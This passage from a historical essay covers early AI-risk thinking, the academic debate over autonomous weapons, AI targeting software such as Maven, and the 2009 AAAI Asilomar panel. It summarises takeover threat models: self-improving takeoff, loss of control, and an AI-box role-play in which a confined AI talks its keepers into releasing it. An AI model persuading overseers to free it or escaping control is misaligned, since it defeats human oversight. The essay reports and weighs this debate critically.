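Yudkowsky also thought that most careless builders would fail because they couldn't give the machine the values they had chosen, rather than because they had chosen the wrong ones. An AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, published in 2008 in a book Bostrom co-edited, generalized this distinction. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) called a failure technical if the AI doesn't work the way its builders think, and philosophical if it does but they have built the wrong thing. The smiley faces are a technical failure, while a machine that successfully protects everyone from harm by taking away their liberty would be a philosophical one.

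Much of the chapter is about why people misjudge machines. Covers of old science-fiction magazines showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had given the alien human desires, and Yudkowsky thought people made the same mistake about AI. He also described a "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy", the mistake of concluding that the future will be full of city-sized cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake them. The machine would also need a reason to bake them. The same objection applies to predictions of robot armies and promises of cures for cancer.

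Yudkowsky warned against general statements about what all AIs will want, since two AI designs could differ more than a person and a petunia. That warning is also slightly at odds with Omohundro's talk, which made a claim about almost every sufficiently powerful system. The two views are compatible if the drives are only means to very different ends, but that requires every such system to plan towards an end.

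The evidence for all this was thin. Bostrom wrote that a machine confined to a text screen might talk its keepers into releasing it, and cited "preliminary experimental evidence". This was a role-playing game from 2002 in which Yudkowsky played the machine and persuaded two volunteers to let it out. Yudkowsky didn't publish the conversations.

In 2003 Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", rather than stopping. He reasoned that somebody would build it sooner or later if it was possible at all, and that it could protect people from other dangers, above all weapons based on nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, he argued, humanity would have to survive the dangers of both. The two parts of his advice are in tension, because taking care slows development.

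### Kurzweil, the summits and the blogs

Far more people learned about the Singularity from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who looked forward to it. Kurzweil, whose conversation had alarmed Bill Joy, published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. He predicted that the Singularity would come in 2045 and, as Burden and colleagues recount, that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years' worth of progress. He expected people to merge with their machines, overcome disease and live as long as they liked. He discussed the dangers, but the book was mainly an optimistic forecast, with dates and graphs.

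The Singularity Institute benefited from that enthusiasm. It held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, with Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the programme, and held one every year until 2012. The summits brought in an audience and donors, but they also presented a warning about extinction alongside a promise of very long life. An outsider could easily mistake the two for a single creed, much as Rees had done. The institute sold the summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, at the end of 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

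The blogs reached fewer people but kept their attention longer. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started Overcoming Bias in November 2006 with support from the Oxford institute. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both contributed to the blog, which was mostly about how to reason well. Yudkowsky wrote there at great length about probability, evolution and self-deception as well as AI. In February 2009 he used those posts to start LessWrong, a discussion site that the Oxford institute sponsored, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. A reader who came for advice on clear thinking would eventually come across the argument about superintelligence, and many of the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows first heard of it on the site. Several of the institute's larger donors came through the Harry Potter fan fiction that Yudkowsky began to publish in 2010.

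The third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, published in December 2009, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky.

### Hanson's objection to a sudden takeoff

The most probing early criticism came from inside this circle. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether one machine could outpace the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a single project might produce an AI able to improve its own design, and that this AI could become more powerful than everyone else combined within weeks or even hours.

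Hanson agreed that machines could transform the world, and even that they could do it fast. Farming and industry had each multiplied the rate of economic growth, and he thought another jump of that size might make the economy double in weeks. But he objected to the idea that this would happen in one place. He argued that useful innovations are mostly small and come from many firms that copy, hire and buy from one another. A capable mind also needs an enormous stock of knowledge, which no single insight can supply. So a project with a small lead would probably keep only a small lead, and its rivals' machines would limit what it could do. He also complained that Yudkowsky relied on abstract ideas about self-improvement that nobody had tested on past cases.

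Yudkowsky replied that the past cases left out the important factor, because farmers and engineers had improved their tools while still using the same human brain. An AI could improve its own intelligence, and each gain would help it make the next, as in a nuclear pile that does little until each fission sets off more than one other. He also noted that chimpanzee brains are built much like human ones, yet only humans went to the Moon, and chimpanzees didn't keep up by trading with them.

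Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had data that could settle the matter. Chess programs took decades to go from the level of strong players to beating everyone, as GiveWell later noted, which is closer to what Hanson would expect. But people had made those improvements, and Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once machines no longer need people to improve them. If Hanson was right, people would see machines go wrong on a small scale and could correct them, whereas if Yudkowsky was right, the first machine able to improve itself had to be safe at the first attempt.

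### What became of the two institutions

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. Timelines connects the closure to internal difficulties in 2023, including a controversy over Bostrom, who apologised that January for a racist email he wrote in the 1990s. Those difficulties can't fully explain the closure, because the university's philosophy faculty had already stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020. By then other organisations were doing much of the work it had started.

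MIRI lasted longer but gave up its original plan. After 2013 it spent less effort on the public and more on the mathematics of safe AI, work it now calls a failure. In its account of its own history, MIRI says that the problem is not on track to be solved in time, that its priority is to inform the world, and that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone solves the problem.

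Yudkowsky took that message to a general audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director from 2015. The book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. The New Statesman (2025) was scathing and denied that Yudkowsky was "a serious person", a criticism more of him than of his argument. Lawfare called the thesis unproven because the book could not settle how hard it is to give a machine the right goals, whether a machine with the wrong ones would defeat humanity, or what would happen before the first superhuman system.

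The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more sympathetic but had similar doubts. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his review of the book of the same title, he was unsure whether a machine's goals are independent of its abilities in the way that matters in practice. He also found it hard to accept the scenario in which the AI releases self-copying nanotechnology that consumes the Earth's surface within hours or days, and suspected that there must be practical bottlenecks nobody had fully accounted for.

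## Academics argue over robots that kill, 2004 to 2011

While Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about machines that did not yet exist, the US Army sent three armed robots, a model called SWORDS, to Iraq. *Attack of the Killer Robots* (Blech, 2007) described them as a metre tall, on caterpillar tracks, with five cameras and a machine gun. A soldier aimed and fired each gun by remote control.

The three SWORDS robots arrived in June 2007 and apparently never saw action. In *Killing Made Easy*, the Sheffield roboticist Noel Sharkey reported two explanations that were circulating. An army official said a gun had started to move when it should not have. Special forces soldiers joked that SWORDS was a resupply vehicle for the Taliban, because a fighter could let it roll past, tip it over and take the weapon. The first ground robot to kill anyone was much cheaper and looked like a toy truck with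 a camera on a stalk. The army had bought it to look for bombs under cars, but one unit loaded it with anti-personnel mines and sent it down alleys after insurgents.

Most of the thousands of ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan dealt with bombs, and they saved many soldiers' lives. Academics worried more about what the Pentagon planned to do next. In its roadmap of December 2007, the Pentagon expected to spend about $4 billion on unmanned systems by 2010. The US Air Force, in its plan for 2009 to 2047, expected people to move from "in the loop", where they make the decisions, to "on the loop", where they monitor the machine's decisions. It also expected a single pilot to command a swarm of aircraft. One person can't steer a whole swarm at once, so the aircraft would have to do more for themselves.

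South Korea was already developing a sentry robot for its border with North Korea that could detect people moving and, Discover reported, shoot them on sight. Accounts differed for years on whether a soldier always had to approve the shot. Israel put machine guns on towers along the Gaza border, which soldiers fired from a control room.

### Sparrow on who would stand trial

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow, the Australian philosopher who had also objected to robot pets, imagined an aircraft with no crew, controlled by a sophisticated AI. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI has not malfunctioned but has acted for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime for this, and Sparrow asked whom they should charge when an AI is in control.

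He thought a war could be fought justly only if somebody could be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argued that killing people when nobody has to answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who decided and why. He accepted that accidents happen, but objected to weapons that would typically leave nobody responsible, and he thought anti-personnel mines had the same fault.

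There are two objections to blaming the programmer, who is the obvious first candidate. If the manufacturer warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets, the army took on that risk by using it. And a machine that learns from experience will make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

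Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow found this reasonable for existing weapons, including cruise missiles. A gunner chooses where to aim. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders only influence what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for its choice.

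The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Putting it on trial makes sense only if a court could punish it, and Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer. The army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but a grieving relative would hardly accept that it had suffered. A machine that could suffer in the right way would be a moral person, so its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and sending it to war to spare soldiers would defeat the purpose.

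Sparrow compared autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders don't fully control but don't understand killing well enough to deserve punishment for it. He expected the same to be true of the weapons for the foreseeable future. An army that used them would therefore wrong either the people they killed, if nobody was held responsible for the deaths, or the officer who was blamed.

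The argument covers fewer weapons than the title *Killer Robots* suggests, because it applies only to machines that form and revise their own aims, which a Phalanx gun doesn't do. One could also reply that ordinary law often holds people liable for things they can't fully control, as when a dog bites a stranger and the owner has to pay. An officer could accept that kind of liability in advance. But paying compensation is very different from being convicted of a war crime, which normally requires that the accused meant to do wrong or was reckless.

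Keeping a person in the loop would avoid the problem, and the manager of the army's largest robot programme assured Sparrow that a person would stay there. Sparrow doubted that this would last. He argued that combat was getting too fast for people, that an enemy could jam the link between operator and machine, and that once one country removed the human, its rivals would have good reason to follow.

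He also saw that a version of the problem arises even if a person decides whether to fire. Engineers were working on displays that would interpret a fighter pilot's sensor data and mark each object as friend or foe. If the display is wrong and the pilot fires, it isn't obvious that the pilot is to blame. Sparrow gave this case one paragraph, but it has turned out to be the most relevant part of the paper.

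### Arkin's case for a more lawful robot

Ronald Arkin, who had spoken at Sanremo, compared robots with real soldiers. His *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* relied heavily on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the army's Surgeon General. About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. About 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

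Angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians, and troops who had lost a member of their team also committed more violations. Arkin argued that a robot would not feel anger or seek revenge. Because it would not need to protect itself, it could also hold its fire when it was unsure of a target, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first. He also expected robots to have better sensors, combine more information, and report soldiers who broke the rules.

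One of his examples was the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He attributed this partly to "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. He thought robots could avoid this error.

The survey shows that soldiers fall well short of the law, but not that a machine would do better, which Arkin himself called a hypothesis. Another difficulty is that his list of reasons why civilians die in war includes not only revenge and recklessness but also genocide, looting and the deliberate killing of civilians for strategic advantage. Commanders usually make those decisions, and a commander who wants civilians dead will not buy a robot that refuses to kill them.

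With army funding, Arkin's laboratory designed an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that controls the robot and the weapon itself, and works roughly as follows:

1. The robot's other software identifies a target and proposes to fire.
2. The governor checks whether the identification is certain enough. If it isn't, the robot holds fire and may try to get a better look.
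3. It compares the situation with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single match blocks the attack.
4. It checks whether the mission's orders require an attack on this kind of target. If they don't, the robot holds fire.
5. It tries different weapons and aiming points, beginning with the most effective weapon, and looks for the option that does the least damage to civilians and buildings. If even that option does too much damage for the value of the target, it blocks the attack.

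In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral. The governor classed the cemetery as cultural property and blocked the attack. In another, the aircraft found an enemy convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor selected a 500-pound bomb and a release point that spared both buildings but might kill whoever was in the taxi.

The second result depended on ratings of a target's military importance, from one to five, that the designers had made up for the demonstration. The governor forbade any harm to civilians or their property when the target was rated one, but allowed a great deal when it was rated five. The simulation also assumed that the aircraft could already tell who was an enemy soldier, which Arkin listed among the "daunting problems remaining".

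Arkin's answer to Sparrow was to settle responsibility beforehand. His larger design, summarised in *Implementation of ethical controls on robots*, included software to advise operators on who would be responsible, and the governor would allow an attack only if somebody had accepted responsibility for it. This identifies someone to blame, but Sparrow's objection was that blaming that person might be unfair. A better answer would have been that a robot that can act only within fixed rules isn't choosing its own ends. It may therefore not be autonomous in Sparrow's sense, and the people who wrote the rules and sent it out can answer for what it does.

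### Sharkey on civilians and proportionality

Sharkey thought the dispute about trials and consciences was premature, given the state of the engineering. A programmer can easily write "if civilian, do not shoot". But the computer needs a definition of a civilian, and the laws of war don't provide one it could use. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian essentially as anyone who isn't a combatant.

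Even with a definition, the robot would have to apply it using cameras, lasers and heat sensors, which might show that something is a person but little else. In a war against insurgents without uniforms, a soldier has to work out what people intend. Sharkey gave the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles, insurgents burying their dead, and a little girl pointing her ice cream at a robot to offer it some.

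He compared the planned robots to the BLU-108, an American munition that releases four warheads over a battlefield. Each warhead searches for a hot object with the profile of a vehicle and attacks it. Over a town, the munition would destroy buses and cars. It covers only a small area, but a robot that identified targets just as poorly could travel as far as its fuel allowed.

Proportionality was a harder problem, because sensors cannot measure it. The law provides no formula for weighing a child's death against an insurgent's. Commanders make that judgement subjectively and may have to defend it afterwards. They also have to allow for bad information. Sharkey cited a report that CIA operators had mistaken a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden and fired a missile that killed three people who, according to locals, were collecting scrap metal. The aircraft was remotely piloted, so the case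 shows how hard the judgement is for people too.

Sharkey thought Arkin's governor was essentially a large collection of if-then rules. He argued that judges don't apply laws blindly, and that no list could cover every situation in a war. He added that a robot without anger also has no sympathy or mercy, and that the army could spend the money on better training and supervision for its troops. He also worried that talk of a robot with a conscience would make good publicity while civilians went on dying. He saw value in the work if Arkin described it more modestly, as a set of safety limits.

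The protocol that Sharkey quoted also requires that a person be treated as a civilian in case of doubt. This supports Arkin's argument, since a robot that doesn't fear for itself can follow the rule strictly. But among insurgents in ordinary clothes, the robot would nearly always be in doubt and would hardly ever fire. An army that wanted it to fire more often would have to lower the required certainty, and whoever did so would be deciding in advance how many mistakes to accept.

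Sharkey's argument also depends more than Sparrow's on the state of technology. Much of it would no longer hold if machines became better than soldiers at recognising civilians.

### How the dispute reached the newspapers

Sharkey was already famous in Britain as a judge on *Robot Wars*, a BBC television series in which amateur teams fought each other with remote-controlled machines. In August 2007, two months after SWORDS arrived in Iraq, he warned in the Guardian article *Robot wars are a reality* (2007) that "we are sleepwalking into a brave new world" in which robots decide whom to kill. He wrote that these robots "are not bright enough to be called stupid", and asked for international legislation and a code of ethics.

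Sharkey's fame helped him get into the papers but made him easy to laugh at. In February 2008 he warned a London military institute that terrorists might soon replace suicide bombers with robots. The Register's *AI prof* (2008) reported this under a headline that ended in "Aiee!" and called him a "media prof". He kept going, and told Times Higher Education in *Danger, danger* (2009) that he had courted attention because armed forces were using unmanned vehicles to kill as well as to watch.

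He also predicted that reliable technology for telling friend from foe was at least fifty years away, as Palmer (2009) reported in *Call for debate on killer robots*. Scientific American, presenting his case, noted that computers couldn't pick a cow out of a barnyard scene. Within about a decade they could do that easily. This doesn't refute his forecast, because friend and foe can look exactly alike, but anyone who relied on the cow example would have underestimated how fast machine vision would improve.

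P. W. Singer, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, published *Wired for War* in January 2009. The book became a bestseller in the United States, and Singer gave a TED talk on it the next month. He said the United States had invaded Iraq with a handful of drones and no ground robots, and within six years had more than 5,000 drones and about 12,000 ground robots. He also described drone pilots who spent twelve hours fighting from a base in Nevada and then drove home to talk to their children about homework.

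Singer mostly described machines that people controlled remotely. His audience learned that robots had become ordinary military equipment, which made Sharkey's warnings easier to believe but probably also encouraged people to confuse drones with autonomous weapons. A few roboticists concluded that they should refuse to build such machines, as *No Evil Robots*, a web page at Simon Fraser University in Canada, urged them to do.

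### The International Committee for Robot Arms Control

In September 2009, Sharkey and Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at Dortmund who worked on arms control, and Peter Asaro, a philosopher in New York. The four had read each other's papers. Fleming (2009) reported in *Campaign asks for international treaty to limit war robots* that the founding followed a two-day meeting in Sheffield. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recalled in *Armed military robots* that one of the four took part electronically.

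ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) asked governments to start discussing arms control for robots. It proposed that they consider banning autonomous weapons, robot weapons in space and unmanned systems with nuclear arms, and limiting the range and weapons of remote-controlled machines. It also stated that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". Sharkey had earlier called for a ban until machines could comply with the laws of war. ICRAC's principle had no such condition, so it would still apply even if better sensors allowed machines to comply.

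A year later ICRAC held a larger workshop in Berlin, with money from a German peace research foundation and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. The participants disagreed about ethics and strategy. A majority adopted a statement, and 21 people signed it, including Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had written *Moral Machines*. Some participants could not vote because of where they worked.

The more detailed Berlin Statement of September 2010 asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons and to limit the number, range, payload and endurance of remote-controlled ones. It also asked them to restrict the development and use of armed machines below a minimum size, and called for at least one person to be legally accountable for every decision to use force.

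The signatories allowed exceptions where automation had "long been customary", or where there was a compelling case for using it to protect people from an immediate threat. A ship's Phalanx gun would probably qualify on both grounds. The signatories refused an exception for robots that needed autonomy to defend themselves or to beat other robots. They wrote that it would be a good thing if the rule made robots less effective in combat.

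The demands about drones were ambitious when the United States was buying as many as it could. ICRAC (2010) publicised a comment that its member Steve Wright had made to the *Guardian*. He said it was naive to think drones would "remain in the hands of governments", and he has proved correct. In November, the *New York Times* covered the meeting. But ICRAC was still a small group of academics, and the large advocacy groups had not taken up its cause.

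### Autonomous weapons in recent wars

By 2026 there was more autonomy in war than in 2007, but few well-documented cases of a machine choosing and killing people by itself. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to its operator, but did not establish that the drones were in autonomous mode at the time or had killed anyone.

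The war in Ukraine supports one of Sparrow's predictions quite strongly. Both sides jam the radio links to small drones, and engineers have responded with software that keeps a drone on course for its target after the operator loses contact. The operator has usually already picked the target, so these drones do not meet the full definition. But the pressure to reduce the human role came from the vulnerability of the radio link, as Sparrow had predicted.

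Whether to make weapons fully autonomous was still an open question in 2026. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had refused safeguards against using the company's AI models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. Fortune (2026) reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and that the company sued.

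### Software that proposes targets

In recent fighting, AI has been used most in software that recommends targets to people. The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. A person approves the attack, so Maven isn't an autonomous weapon.

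The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is about one every minute and a half, though many teams presumably worked at once. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) links Maven to almost all the 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

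One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly. The building had been a school for years, but an American database still listed it as a military site. According to heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, Maven reportedly adopted the entry without anyone checking it.

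People disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the software. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people working with old information. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers would have noticed the change only if they had compared new pictures with old ones. In September, officials involved in an internal Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including too much reliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation recounted in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Palantir denies fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so outsiders can't yet settle the matter.

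These accounts are partly compatible. A person can fail to update a record, and the error can go uncaught because a fast system presents the record as a target and leaves little time to question it. This is close to Sparrow's case of the pilot and the display. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that a UN mission saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. If it was, a prosecutor would have to choose among the officer who approved it, the analysts who did not update the record and the people who designed the process, even though no machine made the final decision.

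Minab is also a problem for Arkin's proposal. His governor would block an attack on a building identified as a school, but a school recorded as a military building would have passed every check. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies existing military tasks can make the same mistakes faster. Arkin had hoped machines would avoid the habit of mind he blamed for the *Vincennes* disaster, but a system that relies on people's records can repeat their assumptions.

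There is little evidence that Maven has protected civilians elsewhere. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined its early use in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017, and found no sign that it had reduced harm. Shabibi also recounts a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven's software picked out a vehicle that American observers had missed. The commander called in an attack that killed two men, and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. The number of strikes that used Maven in those years is secret, so outsiders cannot properly compare strikes with and without it.

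Sharkey's doubts about distinction have held up better than his doubts about machine vision. The software in Syria detected the vehicle, and the dispute is about who was in it. Lewis complained that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools that help to protect civilians and so don't get them. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that by November Palantir had begun to emphasise civilian protection in its sales pitch.

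## The 2009 Asilomar panel of AI researchers

By 2008, Sharkey was warning newspaper readers about robot weapons and the Singularity Institute was warning about superintelligence, but mainstream AI researchers had not responded jointly to either warning. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, thought they should. He was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, which had held the 2005 symposium on machine ethics under its former name. In 2008 he commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI.

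In the panel's terms of reference, AAAI cited Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's Singularity, Asimov's laws and films about machines that escape control. AAAI asked the panel to examine "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about AI, and to consider research guidelines and policies that might constrain what autonomous systems do.

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Most of its 25 members were eminent computer scientists. They included Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team had won DARPA's desert race in 2005, and Andrew Ng, who later co-founded Google's deep-learning team. The British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, also a member, helped write Britain's Principles of Robotics in 2010. The panel read earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but the people best known for that argument weren't members. Nobody came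 from the Singularity Institute or from Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, pointed out that nobody came from machine ethics either.

The members split into three groups and talked by email and phone for several months. David McAllester's group studied popular fears about loss of control, and David Waltz's studied ethics and law. Milind Tambe's group was originally supposed to judge the nature and timing of disruptive advances. It seems to have worked on shorter-term problems instead, and the panel never published any dates for those advances.

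Nineteen panel members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. They had voluntarily paused some experiments, and at the meeting they agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume.

In their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) admitted that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked its association with scientists who took responsibility for their work, and they wanted a report as crisp as the biologists' had been. But they thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had faced an urgent problem, with a new technique, rapid developments and a moratorium in force,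 while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought the sense of urgency about AI came from non-experts, and the co-chairs mentioned Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of the same name.

That is a fair account of the field in 2009. Slow progress is a good reason not to hurry, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous the eventual machine would be. The co-chairs also listed reasons for attention that had nothing to do with Kurzweil: people were relying more on automation, and ready-made toolkits were giving developers outside the research community access to advanced methods.

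### The interim report

According to the report, which is only a few pages long, the public, novelists and futurists dwelt on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked the ordinary uses and problems of AI. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

The panel still wanted more research on understanding and verifying everything a complex system might do. Ordinary testing covers only the cases somebody thinks to try. For example, the makers of a hospital drug pump can test a thousand sequences of button presses, but a proof could show that no sequence produces a fatal dose. Some panellists also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly and distinguish its possible forms, so they could work out how likely each was.

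McAllester's group suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, and sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". But the report doesn't give that rationale. It includes no probabilities or time horizon, and no response to Good's argument or Omohundro's. It also seems odd to reassure the public about a risk while asking for research into how big it is. A final report could have supplied the missing reasons, but none seems to have followed. The interim report was reprinted in a book in 2012, with an abstract noting that the final one had still not come out.

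There was also real disagreement behind the word "overall." Fortnow (2009), *The Singularity*, a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that McAllester, who had chaired the group on loss of control, wouldn't commit to a date for the singularity but thought it could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became genuinely helpful. Later, a computer would improve itself, and the improved version would do the same. Fortnow disagreed and thought people reason in ways that no computer ever could.

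The panel was more specific about nearer-term problems. It wanted more work on AI methods that protect privacy while still letting companies personalise their services. It also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and uncertainties, and hand control back to a person smoothly. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, cited China Airlines flight 006 as an example of a bad handover. In 1985 the autopilot of that Boeing 747 kept compensating for a failed engine while the aircraft lost speed. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

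The panel also discussed criminals and hostile governments, whose future malware might gather information about a person from many sources, reason about it for a long time and then secretly do something damaging. The panellists knew of no such attack, but recommended researching defences before one happened.

Waltz's group considered systems that might one day make or advise on decisions such as a patient's treatment or "the targeting of weapons". It asked who would be liable when such a system did something expensive that nobody had foreseen, and how people would be affected by living with machines that appear to care about them but feel nothing. The group recommended more research and the involvement of ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, which was sensible but left these questions unanswered. Lost jobs and discrimination by software don't appear, and weapons appear only as an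 example, although Sharkey and his colleagues founded ICRAC the month after the report came out.

### The story in the *New York Times*

Panellists presented highlights of their discussions on 15 July 2009 at an AI conference in Pasadena, according to the programme in IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009). Most people who heard of the panel learned of it from an article by John Markoff, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*. "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" went online on 25 July and appeared on the front page that Sunday, before the panel's interim report was out.

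| | Markoff's story, July | Interim report, August |
|---|---|---|
| Mood of the scientists | Impressed and alarmed | Enthusiastic and optimistic, and comfortable about loss of control |
| Limits on research | The scientists were debating them | No limits proposed, and more research in several areas |
| Superintelligence | In the headline, though the article explained further down that the panel largely discounted it | Scepticism, stated directly |
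| Robots that kill | Already here or coming soon | One passing example |
| Jobs | A legitimate concern | Not mentioned |
| Criminal use | A major concern | A major concern |

The headline attributed to the scientists a worry that most of them had met to answer. People who saw only the front page would have come away believing roughly the opposite of what the panel wanted to tell them, although the full article reported the scientists' scepticism and Horvitz's comparison of talk about the singularity with the Rapture, a comparison Rees had also made six years earlier. Fortnow thought the article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". Two days after it appeared, *New Scientist* ran a piece headlined "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?", which AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists among the coverage.

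The subject of Markoff's article was already in the panel's terms of reference, which mentioned loss of control and constraints on autonomous systems. Meeting at Asilomar was also bound to remind reporters of the biologists' moratorium. The panel hoped to calm the public, but its choice of setting and topic made a frightening headline very easy to write. Markoff's article also covered jobs and weapons, and did so better than the panel's report.

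### Replies from people who took superintelligence seriously

The report attracted much less notice than the article, even among people who worried about superintelligence. Some of them came across it late and complained that they could find nothing to justify its conclusion.

The 2012 reprint of Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* included two short replies. Itamar Arel, a machine-learning researcher, thought the report reflected the field's disappointment that its breakthrough had not come. He argued that researchers who had waited fifty years for human-level AI had narrowed their idea of what AI was, but that the breakthrough might still come fairly soon. He wanted them to assume that it could and ask how long people would be able to control the result. He warned that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He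 named deep learning, which transformed image recognition that same year, as one promising approach.

The other reply came from Vinge, who was surprisingly friendly, given his warnings of 1993. He agreed with the panel that collaboration between people and machines was important, and thought it the best way to get a good outcome. He added that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" about the Singularity as people did about climate change, because more and more people would join in the work anyway, mostly for happy reasons, though that is not reassuring if the danger comes from the work itself.

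In slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and that many AI researchers had changed their minds within five years.

### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz concluded that the panel's questions were too big for one study. Early in 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to Stanford University, which accepted it that June and announced it in December. A standing committee would recruit a new panel of experts every five years, and Stanford would keep an archive so that later panels could check what earlier ones had predicted.

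His framing memo listed eighteen topics. Several went well beyond the 2009 report, including warfare, the effect of automation on work, and software that secretly persuades people how to vote. On loss of control, he asked whether the feared outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what research would make them less likely. These questions left the matter more open than the panel's reassurance had, but he thought that delays in using AI, in hospitals for instance, led to deaths, and that this harm would probably continue to outweigh the concerns people had raised. He also worried that premature fear might slow useful research, and wrote that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted".

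Peter Stone, a member of the 2009 panel, chaired AI100's first study panel. Four more of its seventeen members had served in 2009, as had four of the seven people on AI100's standing committee, so it isn't very surprising that the conclusions were similar. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the study panel's report, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". This time the panel gave a reason: nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own, and nobody was likely to in the near future. It noted that every AI application still took years of specialised work.

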